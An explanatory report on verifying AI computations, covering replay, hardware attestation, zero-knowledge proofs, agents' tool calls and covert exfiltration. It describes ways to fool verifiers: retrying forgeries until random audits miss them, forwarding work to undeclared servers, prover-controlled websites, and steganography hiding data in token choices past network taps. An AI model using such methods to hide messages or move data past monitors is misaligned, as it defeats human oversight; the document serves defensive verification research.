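# Verifying AI computations that use external tools and the internet

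## What does it mean to verify an AI computation?

Verifying an AI computation means checking, from the outside, that a data centre ran the computation its operator says it ran. People who depend on AI seldom own the specialised chips that large models run on, and the output alone does not show how it was produced. That output may be text or a file of model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Researchers use two terms from cryptography for the parties: the prover runs the computation and must show that it was as declared, and the verifier checks the declaration. The computation may be training or inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs.

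### A customer and a rival state

The most ordinary verifier is a customer who sends prompts to a hosted language model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what this customer cannot tell from the reply: which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the weights more than it advertised, and whether the answer stopped short. Providers have a motive to save money, but honest mistakes matter too. *DiFR* (2025) describes a bug in the inference service of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that kept the service from choosing the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) and went unnoticed for weeks.

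The customer starts from a strong position, since it wrote the prompt and holds the reply. One equation then captures the whole claim at issue:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, W is the model's weights, F is the procedure that turns a prompt into a reply, and r is a random seed. Models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, giving more probable tokens a higher chance, and the seed determines the outcome of these random choices.

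Verification is harder between rival states. Suppose two governments agree that neither will deploy a powerful model widely until someone has evaluated its risks. Each would want evidence that the other is complying, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might get some. The prover is now a government, or a company on its territory, and the verifier is the other government or an international body like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The verifier did not write the prompts and may not be allowed to read them, because they contain customers' data and perhaps military secrets. The prover will also not hand over its weights to a rival. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately assumes the worst case, in which intelligence agencies and armed forces will use AI for secret purposes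 and a treaty may have to cover those uses as well. The computation to be verified is also much larger than in the case of a customer checking its own replies. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of chips working for months under the control of a state that may put great effort into cheating.

### The verifier's four questions

A customer mostly wants to know whether a particular reply came from a particular model. For verification between states, Baker and colleagues distinguish four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

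- Did the prover carry out the declared work in the way it declared? (They label this subgoal 1.A.) A prover might name one model in its declaration and use another.
- Did the declared work obey the rules? (1.B) A prover might truthfully declare that it trained a model on prohibited biological data, and hope that nobody looks.
- Did the declared machines do anything else besides? (2.A)
- Does the prover have machines that it never declared? (2.B)

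If all four answers are satisfactory, it follows that the prover has committed no large-scale violation. But a prover that intends to cheat needs to get past only one question and will choose the easiest, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it on that question.

Most of the methods that computer scientists have developed address subgoal 1.A, the accuracy of declarations. Their results also help with 2.A, through a method called compute accounting. The verifier counts the chip-hours that the declared machines could have supplied, subtracts the chip-hours that the verified work must have taken, and sees whether enough remains for a secret project. Suppose 1,000 chips run for 100 hours, or 100,000 chip-hours, and each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour. If real workloads reach 40% of that peak, declared work of 1.3 × 10^23 operations accounts for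 about 90,000 chip-hours and leaves 10,000 unexplained. If they reach 50%, the same work accounts for only about 72,000 and leaves 28,000 unexplained. The estimate therefore depends heavily on real utilisation, which Baker and colleagues put anywhere from below 1% to around 90%.

Undeclared machines require different methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using physical inspections and cameras to track chips through the supply chain, starting at the factory, because they doubt that anyone can reliably spot a secret data centre.

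### Replay

The simplest way to check a declared computation is to run it again, which is called replay. A trained model performs fixed arithmetic, so the same weights, prompt and seed produce the same tokens, or nearly the same. The verifier must allow some tolerance because machines differ slightly in their numerical results. Replay has five steps.

The prover begins with a declaration. For inference, it declares what Harack and colleagues call an inference transcript, the complete record of an interaction with a model. A minimal transcript contains a fingerprint of the model, the input tokens, the output tokens and some metadata. An inference plan accompanies the transcript and contains whatever else a checker needs to reproduce the result, such as the type of hardware.

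Next comes a commitment. The prover feeds the transcript through a hash function, a public procedure that boils any file down to a short string, and sends the string to the verifier. Changing a single character of the transcript would change the string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The prover can thus keep the transcript private and yet cannot alter it afterwards without detection. (The verifier may prefer to take such fingerprints itself, with a device on the cable called a network tap.)

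The verifier issues its challenge only then, by choosing at random which transcripts to examine. *IMMACULATE* (2026) adapts this to the commercial case. The provider publishes a hash of its model and logs the numerical scores behind each choice of token, which takes about a kilobyte of storage per token. It returns a commitment to those scores with each reply. An auditor sends ordinary queries and reveals that it is an auditor only after receiving the reply and the commitment.

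The order of these two steps is essential. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) studies a scheme that checks randomly chosen pieces of a single model run, and measures what happens if the prover can work out the choice from its own commitment. The prover can then forge a piece, commit, see which pieces the verifier will check, and retry with a slightly different forgery until the choice misses it. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Even against a check that would catch the forgery 95% of the time, the prover would need only about 20 attempts on average, which would take a quarter of a second. To prevent this, the verifier must supply a fresh random number after it receives the commitment, and accept only one commitment per job, because a prover that could submit several and pick one later would regain its advantage.

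Recomputation is the step that takes the most compute. For states it is also the most awkward, because somebody has to run the prover's model on the prover's data without either side learning more than it should. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both governments trust not to leak, though they call this a tall order. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, a lot of data may enter the data centre but only a few bits may leave, such as a verdict of compliant or not compliant.

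Finally, the checker compares the new output with the declared one. A match shows that the declared inputs lead to the declared output. Baker and colleagues, following earlier work on training data, call this property faithfulness. They also ask for uniqueness, meaning that it should be impractical to produce a faithful declaration without doing the work. A declaration can be faithful but fail this second test. For example, a prover could submit supposed training code that reads finished weights hidden in the data set and writes them into the model. Rerunning the code would reproduce the declared output exactly, although no training took place. A verifier therefore has to inspect the code and data as well as rerun the computation.

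A verifier with the plan, the transcript and enough computing power can in principle establish that the transcript is correct and complete. Harack and colleagues call this proof of inference, and they count secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs as other ways to provide such a proof.

### How many checks are enough

Replaying everything would double the computing bill, so verifiers sample. Let p be the share of transcripts that are false. A single random check misses them with probability 1 − p, and n independent checks all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of catching at least one false transcript is therefore

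1 − (1 − p)^n

If a prover falsifies one transcript in a thousand (p = 0.001), a verifier that makes 300 checks has a 26% chance of catching it. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 checks and 95% with 3,000, since 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection requires about 3/p checks.

The total number of transcripts does not appear in the formula. Three thousand checks give the same assurance whether a service answers a million requests a day or ten billion, so replay can take a small share of a large service's compute. Replay suits the faults that *DiFR* targets, a swapped model or a faulty server, because they show up repeatedly in a random sample. It is weak against rare events. If ten requests in ten billion matter, p is one in a billion, and the verifier needs about three billion checks. Harack and colleagues consider this a real obstacle to governing deployed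 models, because a small amount of use might be enough to help someone design a biological or cyber weapon.

The formula also assumes that checking a false transcript always exposes it. If a check does so only with probability q, then p becomes p times q. For example, Lim and Yong divide one run of a 70-billion-parameter model into 163 pieces, always check the first and last, and draw three more at random from the other 161. If only one of those 161 pieces is bad, an audit has a 1.9% chance of checking it. The verifier would need 37 separate audits of the same fault to have an even chance of finding it, and 160 to have a 95% chance.

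### Secure hardware

Replay needs a second set of machines that the verifier trusts. The main alternatives try to avoid that need, and one relies on features of the prover's own chips. Many modern processors, and some AI chips, can set aside a protected region, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an outsider can learn what is running there. As the machine starts up, the hardware takes fingerprints of the boot software, the operating system and the program. It then produces an attestation by signing the fingerprints with a private key that should never leave the chip. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has already examined. Baker and colleagues would extend the idea to certificates in which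 the chip signs a statement that a particular model produced a particular output from particular inputs.

An attestation proves that a certain program ran unaltered. A prior examination of the program has to establish whether it does what the verifier wants. The verifier must also trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and whoever guards its keys, and must believe that the owner of the building has not tampered with the chip. A customer of a large cloud company may accept this, but it is a lot to ask of rival states, especially given the technology's record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. They think current and upcoming chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state. Flaws in the silicon usually can't be fixed after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100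 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Confidential computing adds little performance overhead. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4 to 8% loss in throughput on the H100. On the same chip, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that replies took 21 to 30% longer, depending on the model. Software may explain much of the difference. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found an overhead of 1 to 3% on the newer B200 when they configured the system well, and 30 to 40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, but they compared the same machine with only the security features switched on or off, so the overhead is hard to attribute to anything else.

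### Zero-knowledge proofs

The other alternative relies on mathematics instead of trust in hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince anyone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that y = F(W, x, r) for weights W that match a published commitment, and the weights stay hidden.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* how a prover constructs such a proof. The prover first rewrites the model's arithmetic as a long list of equations between whole numbers (strictly, elements of a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime). It then commits to every intermediate value and must show that these values satisfy all the equations. Checking the equations one by one would take as long as the original computation, so most large-model provers use sumcheck, which relies on each entry in a matrix product being a sum.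 Over n rounds, sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to a claim about a single point. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the prover must answer with a simple polynomial consistent with its earlier answers. A false claim has only a tiny chance of passing these checks. For *Sable*, Solberg calculates a chance of error of about 2^−103 in each round.

Relying on the proof means trusting some well-studied cryptographic assumptions and trusting that the statement being proved is the right one, but it doesn't require trusting a chip maker or a neutral data centre. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment ties the proof to a particular set of weights, not to a product name, so someone must still confirm that those weights belong to the model the customer paid for.

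Producing a proof takes extra computing time because the prover has to account for every intermediate value, in a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. This time has nonetheless fallen quickly, as a few reported results show. New systems are usually compared with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed on a model with 7 billion parameters. The machines and settings differ from row to row, so only large differences are informative.

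| System | Model | What the prover proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, figures from Xia and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | one pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |
| zkLLM, timed in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388 seconds |
| Lim and Yong | Llama-2-70B | 5 of 163 pieces of one run | 1,259 seconds |
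| *Sable*, from Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | a full sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds |
| FlashProve, from Anthropic, as Solberg describes it | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | stretches of 1,024 tokens, by default checking only the next token after each | about 111 tokens a second |

A *Sable* proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference it covers and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. That is tolerable for a sample of requests but heavy for every request. The provider also has to serve a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic rounds results differently on different machines. In Solberg's tests, this version's top choice of token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. *Sable* is also not yet strictly zero-knowledge. Anyone who collected about 19,000 of its proofs could work out the model's weights, so for now it suits only models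 whose weights are already public. FlashProve does hide the weights.

Like an attestation or a successful replay, a proof of this kind covers only the declared work, so it cannot show that the same chips did nothing else that day.

### Agents and tool calls

So far the model has taken in a prompt and returned text, but it is now often used as part of an agent, a system that works towards a goal over many steps. A language model by itself can only produce tokens, so developers build an agent by placing the model in a loop with other software. The developer's program lists the available tools in the prompt, along with the format for requesting them. The model can then write a request in that format, known as a tool call, to search the web, run code or make a purchase, for example. The program pauses the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.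 The model then continues and may make more calls, sometimes hundreds, before it finishes.

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest train to Vienna on Friday. The model writes a tool call with the address of a railway's website and the date. The program fetches the page and adds it to the model's input, and the model reads it and answers with a price. The transcript therefore contains text from the user, the model, and the railway's computer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a model's input in confidential systems may similarly include documents retrieved from external sources or data that arrives through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

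Replay, attestation and zero-knowledge proofs all check a relation between inputs and outputs, but not the inputs themselves. Replay runs the model on whatever the transcript contains. An attestation identifies the program and at most records what went into it. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that y = F(W, x, r) for an x that both parties already agree on. All three assume that the inputs are given (the checker has the true ones) and complete (nothing else shaped the output). A customer who typed the prompt can vouch for both. In the train example, though, x includes the railway's page, which neither the prover nor the verifier wrote.

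## Why does recomputation fail once a model calls an outside tool?

An agent that uses the web alternates between running its model and reading text from outside its data centre. A verifier can rerun the model on that text but can't rerun the website that sent it, so a replay covers only the model's part of the loop.

### The agent loop

At turn t the model reads a context c_t, which contains everything so far: the user's request, the model's own earlier output and the results of earlier tool calls. It then produces an output

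y_t = f(W, c_t, s_t)

where W is the model's weights and s_t is the random seed for that turn. (The function f does for one turn what F did for a whole reply in the previous section.) If the output contains a tool call, the agent's program carries it out and receives a result

o_t = E(y_t, z_t)

Here E is the environment, meaning whatever software answers the call, and z_t is the state of the world at that moment, such as the contents of a database, the time of day and the account that is logged in. The program adds both pieces to the context, and the next turn begins:

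c_{t+1} = c_t ‖ y_t ‖ o_t

The sign ‖ means that the texts are joined end to end.

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines an agent as a core, which reads the transcript, plus a set of tools that the core may call. Its execution trace lists each step's output and, for each call, the tool, the input and the result. The paper defines a tool as a function from text to text, without the argument z_t. This is enough for keeping a record, but a function always gives the same output for the same input, and a search engine does not. Replaying the environment fails because of this missing argument.

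### Replaying the model

A verifier with the trace can check the model turn by turn. It rebuilds c_t from the recorded outputs and results, runs f with the declared weights and seed, and compares the output with the recorded y_t. It has to start each turn from the recorded context rather than continue from its own outputs. Otherwise, if its copy of the model changed one word in a search query, the verifier would need a result that nobody recorded, and it would have nothing to compare the rest of the run with.

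Reproducing the model's own output is close to solved. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a language model's output exactly on several generations of Nvidia chips, provided the verifier knows the conditions of the original run. Cankaya lists these conditions in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was split between chips, the software versions, and the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes while a service is running, and logging it takes a single integer each time.

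A looser comparison is a much weaker check. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents commit to a level of reproducibility, and for prose it accepts a replay in which only 10% of the characters match. In the same paper, outputs from different providers' models matched by 11.4% on average, so a swapped model could often pass. Loose matching is also riskier for agents than for chatbots, because one changed character in a tool call can mean a different web address or payment.

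Even a perfect match supports only the conclusion that if the tools returned o_1, o_2 and so on, then this model produced y_1, y_2 and so on. Replay does not test whether the tools returned those outputs. A prover that invents a web page and then honestly runs the model on it produces a transcript that replay will always accept. For this kind of falsehood q is zero, so the verifier will never detect it, however many checks it makes.

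### Replaying the environment

Software developers face a related problem when they try to reproduce an agent's mistake. *Chronicle* (2026) gives three reasons why running the agent again rarely repeats the original run: the model's output varies slightly, the tools read outside data that has changed, and retries alter the number of steps. It records what crosses each boundary in the program and replays the recording in place of the live model or tool. Full replay reproduced each of six recorded failures identically 20 times out of 20, without calling a model. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) likewise records every input that could vary, including the model's output, so that the remaining code runs exactly as before.

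A developer can rely on such a recording because the developer made it, but a verifier receives it from the party it distrusts, and replaying it shows only that it is internally consistent. The verifier therefore has to recompute the model's output, which these debugging tools take from the log, and needs some other reason to believe the tool results.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to rerun an agent that uses tools. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, and if the result differs, the tester cannot tell whether the agent or a changed reply caused the difference. A controlled replay avoids this problem by running the agent in a frozen environment that the tester supplies. Besides stored answers, the tester then needs a rule for calls that the recording does not contain, and must reset any simulated data that the agent altered in an earlier attempt.

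When one state checks another's computation, the rerun must also protect confidential information. Scher and Thiergart would rerun workloads in a data centre that must not leak, and Cankaya places the check in an air-gapped environment, one with no connection to the outside. Such a facility cannot repeat a web search live, because the query would reveal information about the prover's work to whoever runs the search engine.

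### One run, step by step

Suppose the user who asked earlier for a train to Vienna now wants the agent to book the cheapest ticket for Friday. The user has a card that takes 25% off one railway company's fares. The agent runs inside a monitored data centre. A network tap fingerprints the traffic on the outside connection, and a verifier later examines the run.

The model begins by writing a search query, which the verifier can recompute exactly from the user's request, the weights and the seed. For the search engine's list of links, the verifier has to rely on the record, because it does not know how the engine ranked the pages or whether the engine adjusted the list to the data centre's location and earlier searches.

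Next, the model picks a link, and the program fetches a page that compares fares. The verifier can recompute the choice of link from the recorded list. The record of the page shows €60 for the company that accepts the card and €48 for its competitor. The record does not establish that another visitor would have seen those prices, or that either company was charging them.

In the third step, the model writes a few lines of code to apply the discount and choose the lower price. The program runs the code in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment on the data centre's own machines, and gets prices of €45 and €48. The verifier can recompute the code, and can also recompute its result if the code does not use the clock, a source of random numbers or the network. If it does, the value it received must be recorded as another input.

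Finally, the agent submits a booking form with the user's name, the date and the card details, and the website returns a confirmation number. The verifier can recompute what the agent entered in the form and read the confirmation number in the record, but it cannot resubmit the form without buying a second ticket. It also cannot tell whether the railway's database contains the booking, or what else the server did with the form.

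The verifier can recompute all four model outputs in the run but only one of the four tool results. Two of the other three, the list of links and the fare page, affected later outputs. If the fare page had shown €44 for the competitor, the same model would have booked the other train, and the replay would still have matched.

### Why the outside half resists checking

The most obvious obstacle is that web pages change. Fares, news and search results may differ within minutes, so an honest prover would often fail a live rerun. That harms the verifier as well as the prover. Cankaya points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether a fault or a violation caused it, and that deterrence weakens if a cheater can blame malfunctions. Because websites change all the time, a cheater would have such an excuse in nearly every case.

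Remote systems also keep hidden state, so even an immediate rerun may get a different reply. Two people who open the same page at the same second may see different content if one is logged in or has used up a daily allowance. To reproduce the reply, the verifier would need a copy of the website's program and database as they were when the model made its request. The website's owner has usually made no agreement with either party and has no reason to hand them over.

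Tool calls that take actions create a different difficulty. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how developers record what agents do, notes that a tool call may send messages, change outside data or set off something irreversible. The record may also be wrong about the outcome even if nobody has tampered with it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies calls that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. An agent that retries such a call may buy two tickets. The paper proposes a wrapper that checks whether the action has already succeeded before retrying. This helps the agent at the time, but a verifier who reads the transcript a month later may find an error message for a purchase that went through, and the booking may have changed since then.

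The main computation may also happen outside the declared system. Suppose the declared model is small and harmless, and only forwards each question to a server abroad and copies back the answer. Replay would confirm every copied token. Compute accounting would also balance, because the declared chips did only the light work the prover declared. But the reasoning would have happened on machines the verifier has never seen, and any safety tests of the declared model would have missed the system that produced the answers. Cankaya's examples of treaty rules include a duty to report both a model and the software built around it. Such a report would reveal that the model contacts a server, but not what runs on that server.

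The most serious problem for the verifier is that the prover may control the server that answers. Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves as specified and does not collude with the company hosting the agent. That is reasonable for a customer who distrusts a hosting company but gets its price data from an unrelated exchange, though not between rival states. In Cankaya's worst case, a government and all its domestic companies count as one prover, so the railway, the search engine and the data centre may all be on the same side. A network tap prevents the prover from inventing a reply afterwards, since the invented text would not match the fingerprint of the traffic. But the prover can set up a website that sends whatever text it wants when it wants, possibly with hidden data inside, and the tap will fingerprint that text like any other traffic.

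### Which tools can a verifier check?

These obstacles do not affect all tools equally. What matters is where the tool runs and whether it remembers anything between calls.

| Kind of tool | Example | What the verifier can recompute | What it must take from the record or on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure local function | A calculator or a sorting program | The call and the result | Only the software version and settings |
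| Local tool with memory | A database inside the data centre | The call and the result, given a starting copy and every later change in order | That the copy and the list of changes are complete |
| Remote read | A web search or a fetched page | The call | The reply and the state of the server behind it |
| Remote write | A booking or an email | The call | The reply and the effect on the world |
| Another AI model | A specialist model that the agent consults | The call, and also the answer if the model runs inside with declared weights | For an outside model, the answer and how it came about |

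The verifier has to establish which connections a tool can open before deciding how to check it, because the tool's name isn't enough to determine which row it belongs in. A code sandbox is a local tool until somebody gives it internet access, and then any program inside it can read from and write to remote systems. A calendar may store its entries inside the data centre and still fetch updates from elsewhere.

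Tools with memory need more careful records than pure functions do. If two agents share a database, the result of a query depends on which agent wrote to it first, so the log must preserve the order of their calls. *From Agent Traces to Trust* lists what the record of a single call should contain: the tool, the format it expects, the values the agent supplied, the result, and what later used the result. The last item lets an investigator trace a false result through the rest of the run.

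A call to an outside AI model is a remote read with a great deal of unseen computation behind it, as in the messenger example. The main model is often outside too. Grigor and colleagues observe that the operators of many deployed agents rent the model from another company and run only light connecting code themselves. An outside party checking such an operator cannot recompute even y_t, because the operator has neither the weights nor the technical details of the run. Grigor and colleagues treat the rented model as a trusted component and focus on proving that the operator did not alter what passed to and from it.

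### Ordinary programs inside the data centre

In the third step of the Vienna run, the agent ran a short program, which is one example of computation that involves no AI model. AI chips can also run other such work, including physics simulations and screening of possible drugs. If the verifier cannot account for this work, a prover could describe a secret training run as a weather forecast. Baker and colleagues set out five options.

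Two of them remove the problem by changing how the prover works. The prover could move ordinary programs to ordinary processors, where they would not use up AI chip-hours. Agents often work this way already, since the small programs they write seldom need an AI chip. Or the prover could do the job with a neural network, so that the verifier can check it as AI work. For example, an agent could do arithmetic in the model's own text instead of calling a calculator. The verifier could then replay the arithmetic as inference, but language models do arithmetic slowly and are prone to errors.

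The other three options leave the program as it is. The most rigorous is a replay protocol designed for the program. Long simulations usually save their state at intervals, so a verifier can pick two consecutive saved states at random and rerun the stretch between them. If a simulation saves its state 1,001 times, rerunning 30 of the 1,000 stretches takes about 3% of the original computation. If a program examines many separate items, such as candidate drugs, the verifier can rerun a random sample.

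Sampling has the same weakness here as it has for inference. Baker and colleagues discuss a prover that joins parts of different training runs and presents them as one run. Only the joins are false, so a random sample will probably miss them, and the verifier needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. A prover can also exaggerate how much computing a program took. It might declare the same simulation twice, or submit code padded with unused calculations and skip them in the real run. The verifier can catch the first trick by looking for near-duplicates. Baker and colleagues consider the second harder to counter, because somebody has to find the useless calculations in the code.

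The fourth option is to classify the work as non-AI without rerunning it, by examining the code, data movement or machine layout. Physical measurements might help. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, and refers to recordings of training, inference and non-AI work in which some training is hidden inside declared inference. Classification supports a weaker conclusion than replay because it may show that a program is not AI training without showing that it produced the declared result. The last option, if the work is not sensitive, is to let the verifier inspect it directly.

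All five options concern programs whose code and data are inside the data centre. A weather simulation that downloads new measurements every hour gets some of its data from outside, so the verifier can replay it only from recorded measurements.

### Attestation and zero-knowledge proofs stop at the same boundary

A trusted execution environment does not remove the limit. Its attestation identifies the program that ran, and if that program fetched a page, the hardware can also sign the text that arrived, which is a better record than the prover's word. But the signature doesn't identify the program that ran on the railway's server, because that server either has no such hardware or nobody asked its hardware to sign anything.

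Monitors attached to AI chips also cannot authenticate what an outside tool returns. *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate processor that observes the data going in and out of an AI chip and checks it against agreed rules. A web page reaches the chip as a sequence of numbers, like any other part of the prompt. The monitor can record those numbers but cannot determine from them whether the page was genuine.

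A zero-knowledge proof is limited by the statement it proves. For one turn of an agent, that statement is y_t = f(W, c_t, s_t), where the input c_t includes the earlier tool results. To prove o_t = E(y_t, z_t) as well, the prover would need the website's program to express as equations and the website's database to use as a secret input, but it has neither. Only the railway could construct that proof, and even then the proof would show that the railway's software gave this answer from this database, not that the fares in the database were right.

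Designs for verifiable agents therefore treat outside replies separately. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) runs the agent's code in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the program ran correctly, and adds a web proof to establish which server sent each outside reply. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) lets one agent prove a fact about data, such as that a balance exceeds some limit, without revealing the data. A compromised agent cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement about the data it has committed to, but it could still commit to false data. This weakness is the "source-integrity gap" in the paper's subtitle.

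### Who has stated the problem, and who assumes it away

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial service in which an operator puts down a deposit and loses it if others rerun a request and get different bytes. A committee of verifiers decides disputed cases, usually by a two-thirds majority. The signed request can include a single hash covering any outside documents and tool results in the prompt, so the committee can confirm that the operator used a particular web page, but its vote does not depend on where the page came from. Alves and colleagues acknowledge that agents which call outside tools need recorded transcripts, and they leave signed logs of those calls to future work. This gap affects their leading examples, trading bots and judges for prediction markets, which depend on outside prices and news.

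Grigor and colleagues argue more generally that existing methods of verifying computation cover one run of a fixed program, whereas an agent takes many steps and combines models, tools and sometimes people.

Most published replay schemes were built for the simpler case of a model that takes in a prompt and returns text. *DiFR* concentrates on sampling from a single language model. Its experiments leave out some practices, including constrained decoding, which developers commonly use for tool calls to force a model's output into a set format. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, look for stolen weights hidden in a server's ordinary replies. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* tests how well a permitted computation predicts each output from the measured inputs, so it takes those inputs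 as its starting point. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to exact replay, from random seeds to hardware errors, and mention only in passing that the verifier must also fix the model version and the inputs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a network-tap design for traffic between a language model and outside customers. The design places no limit on what the inputs may contain, and it explicitly assumes that at least roughly as much data will leave as enter. This assumption suits a chatbot because each token of a streamed reply is sent with about 200 bytes of overhead. An agent can violate it by sending a one-kilobyte query and downloading a one-megabyte page.

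In his working paper, Cankaya goes further and requires that a verifier be able to recompute nearly all outgoing traffic from the activity it has observed. He asks readers how feasible this is, since the same cables also carry file transfers, remote logins and messages that coordinate the machines. Tool calls formally meet the requirement, because a query is a model output that the verifier can recompute from the recorded context. But that context includes pages that outsiders wrote. If a page contains an instruction to search for a particular phrase and the model follows it, the query will match the verifier's recomputation, even if the prover wrote the page.

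## How can data get out through traffic that passes the checks?

A verifier recomputes outgoing traffic to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of the monitored data centre. A thief who has broken into a company's servers may want the model's weights, which can fill a terabyte. A prover that secretly runs forbidden work on its declared machines will want the results. Both must get the data past a network tap and a possible replay, so they need a covert channel, a way to send information through something that nobody checks for hidden messages. One option is steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking data. A popular AI service sends out plenty of such data, even if its model has no tools and only answers prompts.

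### Why honest runs differ

A prover can hide a message in its output because the verifier tolerates differences between the output and its replay that can arise even when the prover is honest. If a replay with a known seed always reproduced the output exactly, there would be no room for a hidden message.

Rounding causes most of these differences. A chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a chip kept only four significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. A model's output depends on billions of such sums. The errors are tiny, but when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, an error can change which one is chosen. The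 model then continues from different text, and the two runs diverge.

The order of the additions depends largely on the batch, the group of requests that a chip processes together. To save time, serving software uses different routines for small and large batches, and these routines add numbers in different orders. A 2025 report by the AI company Thinking Machines, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, found that hosted models give inconsistent answers mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. *DiFR* cites the company's finding that 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs, although the software always picked the most likely token. The differences can affect whether an answer is right. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

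Most of these differences only look random. In the experiments in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, a reply could change with the number of other requests in the batch, but never with their contents. The only true randomness the paper found came from a few routines for compressed weights that add the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finish.

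The random choice of tokens gives a prover far more freedom than rounding does. A verifier that does not know the seed can check only whether each token was plausible, so a prover could encode a message by choosing among the plausible tokens. Rinberg and colleagues note that the best steganographic schemes for language models hide almost as many bits as the text's randomness allows. Recording the seed removes this freedom as long as the prover does not also choose the seed, because the verifier could not predict a freely chosen seed.

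### How many bits can a reply hide?

Let A_t be the set of tokens the verifier would accept at position t of a reply, and let |A_t| be the number of tokens in that set. If the set contains one token, the prover has no choice and can hide nothing there. With two tokens it can hide one bit, with four tokens two bits, and in general log₂|A_t| bits. Over the whole reply, the prover can hide at most the sum of these amounts.

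Information theory gives the general form. Let Y be the output, M the hidden message, and C everything that the verifier knows and can recompute from. Then

I(M; Y | C) ≤ H(Y | C) ≤ Σ_t log₂|A_t|

The term on the left is the information about the message that the output adds to C. The middle term is the entropy of the output Y given C, the average number of bits needed to describe Y to somebody who already has C. The output can therefore carry no more information about the message than the entropy left after the verifier has recomputed all it can. This limit holds for any code, so the verifier does not have to guess which one the sender used. The test in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* uses the same principle that more predictable tokens leave less bandwidth for other information.

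Without any check, an output token can be any of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, so each one can carry log₂ 151,936, or about 17.2, bits of data.

### Measuring the capacity

Rinberg and colleagues measure how much of this capacity remains when a verifier replays the computation. They assume that an attacker fully controls the server that runs the model. Another server logs each prompt, reply and seed, and an isolated verification server examines a random sample of the log. This server feeds the prompt and the recorded reply into the model together and obtains the scores for every position in one pass, which typically gives three to five times the throughput of generating the replies again.

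For each token, the verification server estimates how likely an honest run with the recorded seed was to produce it, given rounding noise. Tokens above a likelihood threshold count as safe. The server classifies the rest by their rank in the model's original scores, as suspicious if they were among the top candidates and dangerous if they were further down. Separating the two groups keeps the bound on leaked data low, because a suspicious token from the top eight can carry only 3 bits, while a dangerous one could carry 17.

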